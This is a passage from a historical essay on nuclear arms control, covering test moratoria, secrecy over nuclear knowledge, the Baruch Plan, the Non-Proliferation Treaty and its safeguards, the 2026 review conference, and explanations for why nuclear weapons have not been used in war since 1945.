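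Explosions of this size could help a country check the safety of its warheads or improve a fission design, but they are far smaller than the tests that proved the hydrogen bomb, and they put almost nothing into the air. In March 2026 DiNanno told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what form its tests would take, and he did not rule out full underground explosions. The ban on atmospheric tests, which protects bystanders from fallout, has so far been the most secure part of the ban. Officials had not discussed a return to such tests, according to Republic World's *Top US Official Does Not Rule Out Resuming Underground Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026).

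Wright said again in May 2026 that there was no need for explosive tests, although he and the head of the nuclear weapons agency acknowledged that the president could order one. On 24 September the Russian foreign ministry said it was particularly alarmed by American statements about starting test preparations (RIA Novosti, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. In early October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In mid-November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing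 (Vedomosti, *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026).

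## Controlling nuclear knowledge and materials

A test ban does little to stop a country from building a first, simple fission bomb, since the United States used one on Hiroshima without a full test. To keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, governments have relied on secrecy about how they work and control over the uranium and plutonium in them. Secrecy came first, and a physicist proposed it before any government did.

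### Szilard's appeal to other physicists

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and later assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain such a reaction and that Nazi Germany might use it for a bomb. On 2 February he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results to themselves.

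Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, thought the danger was remote. Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and that Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. By Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

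In March 1939 experiments at Columbia made a chain reaction look more likely, and the physicists there agreed to hold back their papers. Voluntary secrecy needed everyone's consent, and Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed the American press already had the news. His group published in March and again in April. Within days of the April paper, the chemist Paul Harteck told the German military that nuclear physics might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in existence. By then the Americans had abandoned secrecy and published too.

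Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. He persuaded Fermi, who was annoyed, to withhold a measurement showing that graphite, a cheap material, would suit a reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite in 1941 and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. Some historians think this mistake crippled the German project, while others think cost and wartime priorities mattered more. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed American papers on fission before publication, and authors withheld the sensitive ones. But in 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

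*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the researcher Katja Grace, who judged that Szilard achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace adds that his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to.

### Secret from the moment it exists

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act had a section on the dissemination of information. In February 1946, while Congress was working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. The act that Congress passed that summer had a section on the control of information instead.

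Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, "restricted data" was secret from the start and stayed so until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. The term covered all data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government interprets the rule to include restricted data that a private citizen works out alone from public sources. Passing on restricted data in order to injure the United States could be punished by death.

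The act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had taken part in the wartime project. This gave the British government another reason to want its own bomb. It decided in January 1947 to build one and tested it in October 1952. Secrecy did not prevent an ally with experienced scientists from getting the weapon.

By the time Congress passed the act, the Soviet Union already had much of the information it was meant to protect. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and others at Los Alamos had passed on information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the first attempts at nuclear control, describes a memorandum of September 1944 in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant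 warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. Spying could not relieve the shortage of uranium that held back the Soviet programme in its early years.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for The Progressive, a small monthly magazine in Wisconsin. He had no access to classified weapons data and worked from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons more than it kept foreign governments from building them. The Department of Energy, by then responsible for nuclear weapons, asked the magazine not to publish the article. When the editors refused, the government went to court.

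American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court declined to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But on 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered The Progressive not to publish its article. He did not think it would tell anyone how to build a bomb in practice, but he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His reasoning is close to Hans Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the worse forecast, and like that rule it can justify almost any restriction.

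The government's case soon weakened when a researcher for the defence found a more revealing report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case the next day, and the article appeared in the magazine's November issue. The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the government can constitutionally apply the "born secret" rule to private citizens. Nobody has shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb.

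### What secrecy cost public debate

Secrecy confined the 1949 argument over the hydrogen bomb to a few dozen people and made it hard to judge afterwards. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) had full access to the Atomic Energy Commission's files for *Atomic Shield*, its official history, but twenty years after the events they still could not disclose how the successful design differed from the original Super. They called it the "New Super" because its real name was secret, and they left out the numbers a reader would need to assess the debates over how many weapons to build. They admitted that they had not given proper credit to either Stanislaw Ulam or Edward Teller. Readers therefore could not check the claim, which had badly damaged Oppenheimer in 1954, that the bomb's opponents had delayed it.

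Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, without properly informing them, to study how the body retains it. In April 1947 a Commission official told staff to classify documents on human experiments that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned most of the patients' names only in the 1990s.

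Zaidi and Dafoe list secrecy as one of the factors that weakened support for international control. Citizens and legislators had to judge plans for controlling a technology that no one could legally describe to them in full.

### Why fissile material is easier to control

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much protection secrecy still offered. It asked young physicists without access to secret files to design a fission bomb from public sources. In less than three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible, though they would still have needed fissile material to build the bomb.

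Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and almost none occurs naturally in usable form. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is of the right kind, and separating it, a process called enrichment, requires an elaborate industrial plant. Reactors produce plutonium, which operators then have to extract from the used fuel. A government that wants fissile material has to make, buy or steal it, whereas a thief can copy a document without its owner noticing. Controlling fissile material also limits hydrogen bombs, because each one needs a fission bomb to set it off.

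*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out a detailed plan based on this scarcity. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, whose government committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of five that wrote it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report records that its consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Governments that only promised not to build bombs would still run mines, reactors and enrichment plants, which serve peaceful and military purposes alike until a late stage, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. A single enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The report doubted that able scientists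 would want such work, which it compared to serving on a Prohibition squad, and without them an inspection agency might not recognise a new kind of plant.

They proposed instead to make the dangerous activities themselves illegal for nations. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium mines and run all enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Nations could still run research reactors and some power reactors under licence. If a country operated its own uranium mine, that would be a violation and a warning to other countries, whatever the mine's purpose. The authority would also distribute its plants among nations, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

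The plan's designers mistakenly thought suppliers could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb, so they expected to leave about half of all atomic power in national hands. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not possible. The authority would have had to own far more of the industry than the designers expected, which would have made the plan even harder for governments to accept.

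### How Baruch changed the plan and why it failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) calls dramatic and prophetic. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan.

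| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | An international authority owns or leases them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Early steps | The authority takes over activities by stages, starting with raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
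| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage, with no date | The United States gives them up at a later stage, with no date | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Violations | An early warning gives other nations time to act | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators, and the veto remains |

Baruch's most controversial change was to abolish the permanent Security Council members' veto over punishment for atomic violations. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The survey mattered more, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources at the start while the United States gave up very little. The United States could then have left the process with its bombs intact.

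In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The American and Soviet governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, and information about the American programme. Both countries kept developing weapons during the talks, and the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in July.

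Americans remembered the offer as generous. TIME's *The Atom*, written after the first hydrogen bomb test, called it "perhaps the most remarkable offer in the history of nations". According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, the Soviets thought the United States wanted to make its lead permanent. The original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably not have done better. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and the plan would still have had foreigners surveying and running mines inside the Soviet Union while the Americans kept their bombs for an unstated time.

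### The bargain of 1957 and 1968

Governments eventually built the system that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected in 1946. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it, but it does not own their mines, reactors or enrichment plants. Some people now want to copy this model for artificial intelligence.

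This approach had an early and serious failure in 1974, when India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. Canada had provided the reactor in the 1950s in return for a promise to use it peacefully, and India described the explosion as peaceful. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not breaking it. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the conditions on their nuclear exports.

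Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

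Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by 1968 each superpower could devastate the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Thermonuclear arsenals had done much to create that mutual vulnerability, so the argument supports part of the claim that the hydrogen bomb led to new institutions. But the two governments also had an ordinary interest in keeping a powerful weapon to themselves, and the treaty let them do so.

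### How safeguards work and where they failed

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each plant, the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the measurements were perfect and nothing was missing, the result would be zero. But measurements have errors, and these become important in large plants. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, so the agency has to combine accounting with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

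The audit also covers only what a government declares. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Part of it was at the site the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which governments supply more information and inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. By early 2003 inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and they found no nuclear weapons programme either.

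In North Korea, the inspectors did detect the problem. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to visit two suspicious sites in 1993, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years and then collapsed. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the refusal. The 1946 report had called for a warning early enough for other countries to act. Other governments had that warning but could not agree on a way to stop North Korea that they considered worth the risk of war.

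Leaked knowledge also weakened the control of materials. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for an enrichment industry contractor. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Secrecy about how to make fissile material may therefore matter more than secrecy about the bomb itself.

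### Kennedy's forecast and the abandoned programmes

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. By 1975 there were between five and seven, depending on whether one counts India after a single test and Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. Today there are nine.

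This is a good outcome, but the comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy warned of what might happen if governments did nothing, and his figures reflected how many countries could build a bomb more than how many wanted one. The number of abandoned programmes is better evidence. Verfassungsblog counts 31 to 38 national programmes that were begun or considered. Subtracting the nine present nuclear powers leaves 22 to 29, or about three-quarters, that ended without a lasting arsenal.

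| Country | How far it went | When it stopped | Likely main reasons | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Extensive research | Late 1960s | Cost, other military needs, opposition at home | 1970 |
| South Korea | Early programme | Mid-1970s | American pressure and protection | 1975 |
| Taiwan | Advanced research | 1970s and again in 1988 | American pressure | 1970 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants outside full safeguards | About 1990 | Civilian government and better relations with each other | 1995 and 1998 |
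| South Africa | Six finished bombs | 1989 to 1991 | End of the Cold War and of apartheid | 1991 |
| Libya | Bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design | 2003 | Sanctions, pressure and the wish for better relations | 1975 |

Taiwan and Libya pursued weapons while members of the treaty. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined only after they had changed course. Membership did not prevent any of these programmes or cause the governments to end them, although safeguards made it easier for the last three countries to prove that they had stopped.

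The treaty may still have persuaded many governments never to start a weapons program. Countries with no interest in the bomb were more likely to join, but Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to adjust for this and found that members were substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such studies depend on estimating what governments would have done without the treaty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

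American pressure to forgo nuclear weapons worked best on countries that depended on the United States. Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions look ineffective because the governments most vulnerable to them gave up early or never started, so the visible cases are the governments that resisted. Alliances also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without them partly because the United States promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. This restraint therefore depends partly on a threat to use nuclear weapons, and it may weaken if allies stop believing the promise.

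Some countries that appeared to show restraint were unable to build a bomb. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seventeen dedicated weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that began later had done so. He blames political leaders who interfered with their own scientists. Export controls and the need to hide the work from inspectors probably slowed the later projects too, so poor management and the treaty are not entirely separate explanations.

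The evidence suggests that controlling materials gave alliances, pressure and changes of government time to work. Secrecy delayed the Soviet Union much less. But governments that gave up nuclear weapons, or attempts to build them, have not always been safer. Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya was overthrown and killed in 2011 after Western countries intervened in support of a rebellion. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads and Gaddafi never had a bomb, but both cases give other governments a reason to hesitate before disarming.

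### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, when the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed again. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, observes that no three conferences in a row had failed before, although the latest came remarkably close to agreement.

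The immediate dispute was over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus. Each side could accuse the other of undermining the system, because the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and two nuclear-armed states had bombed sites that the agency was supposed to inspect.

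Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because a dispute of this kind caused each of the last three failures. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The conference drafts support the second explanation. According to the United Nations account, by the fourth version negotiators had removed criticism of growing arsenals, language on a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. Agreement on Iran would have produced a document with much weaker demands on the nuclear powers than those in the first draft.

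The treaty's five nuclear powers were making no more progress on disarmament outside the conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), New START had expired without a replacement, China was enlarging its arsenal, France had announced that it would do the same, and none of the five was negotiating on disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' senior disarmament official, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own.

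The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, and no member left the treaty over it. But divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses remained six months later, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026). The next review is due in 2031.

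## Why no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and four others have built their own. None of the nine has exploded one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, although several have fought long wars and lost some of them. Restraint on using nuclear weapons has held better than any other restraint on them, but scholars disagree about why.

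Most explanations for why no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945 rely on deterrence, a nuclear taboo or luck. A nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, whatever the military gain. All three may have played a part, but they lead to different expectations.

| | If deterrence is the cause | If a taboo is the cause | If luck is a large part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
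| Opponents with nuclear weapons | No use, and no all-out war | No use | Some crises that nearly ended in use |
| Opponents that cannot retaliate | Use when it would help | No use, even when it would help | No clear expectation |
| Secret records of the time | Fear of retaliation | Moral discomfort, or no discussion of the option | Accidents and errors that leaders did not know about |
| The future | Safe while retaliation is certain | Safe while the belief lasts | Unsafe, however long the record |

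### Deterrence

In 1946 Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon*, one of the first books on nuclear strategy. He wrote that the American military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He reasoned that since no air defence could stop every bomber and one bomber could now destroy a city, an attacker would have to expect terrible losses if the victim could still strike back. Brodie also thought that the size of a country's arsenal would soon stop mattering. If 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck a country's economy, a rival with 6,000 would gain little from the extra 4,000.

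Brodie's argument did not yet fit the facts in 1946, when the United States had about ten bombs and the Soviet Union had none. A large country might have survived an attack with the fission bombs of the time. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost more than 20 million people. Hydrogen bombs made it much less likely that a country could survive an attack. Once both sides had them, Brodie's claim no longer depended on how many bombers reached their targets.

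Deterrence still depended on whether the victim's weapons would survive an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on their airfields, so having hydrogen bombs was not enough to deter one. In 1960 the United States began to address this problem by deploying missile submarines, which an enemy could not easily find.

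The record between nuclear powers fits deterrence fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years without openly going to war with each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, as India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999, but neither conflict became a general war. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director thinks such events challenge the logic of deterrence. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though fear of them may have helped end it within days.

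John Mueller objects that memories of the Second World War would have kept the great powers at peace even without nuclear weapons. This is hard to rule out for Europe but less convincing for India and Pakistan, which have fought repeatedly.

Deterrence explains restraint less well in wars between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation in kind cannot fully explain why the nuclear power held back. China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers' leaders seem to have assumed, correctly, that the other side would not use its nuclear weapons.

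### The nuclear taboo

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains these cases by a taboo that developed gradually after 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she studied what American leaders said in private about using nuclear weapons against Japan and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. She found that leaders had hardly any inhibition about using them in 1945, and that by 1991 officials barely considered the option.

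During the Korean War, in November 1950, President Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. The record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 shows President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They evidently did not believe in the taboo themselves, but it still restrained them because they expected allies and world opinion to react badly. They also had practical reasons to hold back, since Korea had few good targets and the armed forces wanted to keep their bombs for a war in Europe.

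In Vietnam, the United States lost a long war to an opponent without nuclear weapons. Four physicists who studied the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons there for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that they would achieve little against troops in forest, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to the other side. In February 1968, President Johnson learned that his generals had begun to plan for nuclear use and ordered them to stop. His successor, Richard Nixon, was less inhibited, and any taboo against nuclear use restrained him less than it did his adviser, Henry Kissinger. On a White House tape from April 1972, Nixon says he would rather use the nuclear bomb than the options Kissinger has listed, and Kissinger replies that it would be too much.

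Iraq in 1991 is Tannenwald's clearest case, because it had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to defend it. President Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, while his government let Iraq believe that he might. But the United States was about to win easily without them. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had ordered a study of nuclear options and found that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to seriously damage one armoured division spread out in the desert. He showed the result to the defence secretary, then had it destroyed because he did not want anyone to find it. His secrecy suggests a taboo, but the result also suggests that he would have had little use for the weapons anyway.

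None of these cases fully separates the effect of the taboo from that of military usefulness or fear of a wider war. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul describes a tradition instead, which he thinks leaders follow partly to protect their country's reputation and partly because using the weapon once would make it easier for others to do so. Such a tradition is weaker than a taboo, since a leader who respects it still weighs the consequences of using the weapon and may one day find them acceptable.

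Russia's war against Ukraine is a recent test. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has promised to fight for it. President Putin has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use since February 2022, but he did not order it when his forces retreated in the autumn of 2022 or when Ukrainian troops entered the Russian region of Kursk in 2024. American officials had privately warned Moscow of severe consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had publicly opposed nuclear threats. Putin therefore had reasons to refrain even if he felt no moral inhibition.

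### Survey experiments on the taboo

Documents show what leaders wrote or said, which may differ from what they felt. Since about 2010 some political scientists have tested for a taboo among ordinary citizens instead. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of an invented crisis and compare the answers.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, had Americans read a news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of people, and the versions given to different groups of respondents differed mainly in each strike's chance of success. About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance, and just over half did when the conventional strike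 had only a 45 per cent chance. People who rejected the nuclear option mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. This fits Paul's tradition better than a taboo, because people who think an act is wrong in itself should still reject it when the alternative is less likely to work.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) used a harsher story in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can either march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

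| What the bombing would involve | Share who preferred it to the march on Tehran |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombs, 100,000 Iranian civilians killed | 67% |
| A nuclear weapon, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% |
| A nuclear weapon, 2 million civilians killed | 48% |

The first two rows give a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons as such. This aversion reduced support for the bombing by a little over 11 percentage points, a real effect but smaller than one would expect if most people found the act unthinkable. A twentyfold increase in the number of dead reduced support by only another 8 points. This result fits Günther Anders's belief that people cannot feel the difference between very large numbers of victims.

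Later studies found that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and the laws of war. Most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians deliberately, and support for the bombing was lower when people had considered such questions first. *Still Taboo?* (2021), by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, found that support also fell when respondents read a vivid account of what a nuclear weapon does to its victims. But in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran parallel experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that support for a nuclear strike was not limited to Americans and rose in all four countries when the nuclear option worked better.

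These experiments show that a large part of the public would probably accept a nuclear strike if a president ordered one and gave plausible reasons, so public opposition alone does not explain a president's restraint. The experiments cannot show what a president would do. Respondents kill nobody and will not have to live with the consequences of their choice. The scenarios also give them a reliable estimate of success and leave out much of the aftermath, whereas Powell had to ask whether the weapon would be of any use. And if a taboo works by keeping advisers from presenting the nuclear option to a president, an experiment that presents it to respondents removes most of the taboo's effect.

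War games provide some evidence about people closer to the decision. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. War games are hypothetical too, but the players knew the subject and had to defend their choices to colleagues.

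### Near misses and luck

A false alarm or an accident can start a nuclear war without anyone deciding that the gains outweigh the losses. Neither deterrence nor a taboo on striking first offers much protection if a commander thinks the enemy has already fired. Deterrence also adds to this danger because it requires weapons that are ready to fire. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, lists about 2,100 warheads on high alert.

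In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of almost 4 megatons, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that would have armed it. An engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 contained several such moments. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him down. Other accounts by Soviet submariners are less dramatic. On the same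 day, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory by mistake. Most of President Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb and invade Cuba. They did not know that Soviet troops there had about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads, which the American government learned only thirty years later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so even if he had reported an attack, others would have had to believe it.

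In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that historians and officials credit good management when a nuclear crisis ends well, even though some outcomes depended on things nobody controlled or on someone disobeying procedure. He argues that this belief in control makes the next generation overconfident. Some of those involved in such crises have also credited luck. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later subtitled an article about it *Homage to Plain Dumb Luck*.

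A sceptic could answer that what looks like luck was partly safeguards working as intended. The switch in the Goldsboro bomb was there to prevent an explosion, and it did. Petrov's job was to judge whether an alarm was real. A 2014 Chatham House study, which Pelopidas co-wrote, listed thirteen incidents since 1962 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all thirteen without it would have been 0.9¹³, or about 25 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each, it would have been 88 per cent. The good record is therefore only weak evidence that the typical near miss was less dangerous than it looks in retrospect, and it covers only the incidents that governments have disclosed.

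Pelopidas's view is hard to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with luck. If he is right, archives should keep revealing dangerous episodes that leaders knew nothing about, and so far they have. His argument is most useful as a warning against treating eighty years of non-use as proof that deterrence or a taboo works.

### The growth of the arsenals

Governments built nuclear weapons in enormous numbers even as they refrained from using them. In the table below, the figures up to 1963 come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, in which CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reproduces older estimates. These figures are somewhat too high for the early years. For example, the table lists 369 US warheads in 1950, but declassified records show about 300. The peak and the current total are estimates by Kristensen and colleagues.

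| Year | Warheads in the world | Each ■ is about 5,000 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 236 | | First Soviet fission test |
| 1952 | 1,055 | | First American multimegaton test |
| 1955 | 3,267 | ■ | First Soviet test in the megaton range |
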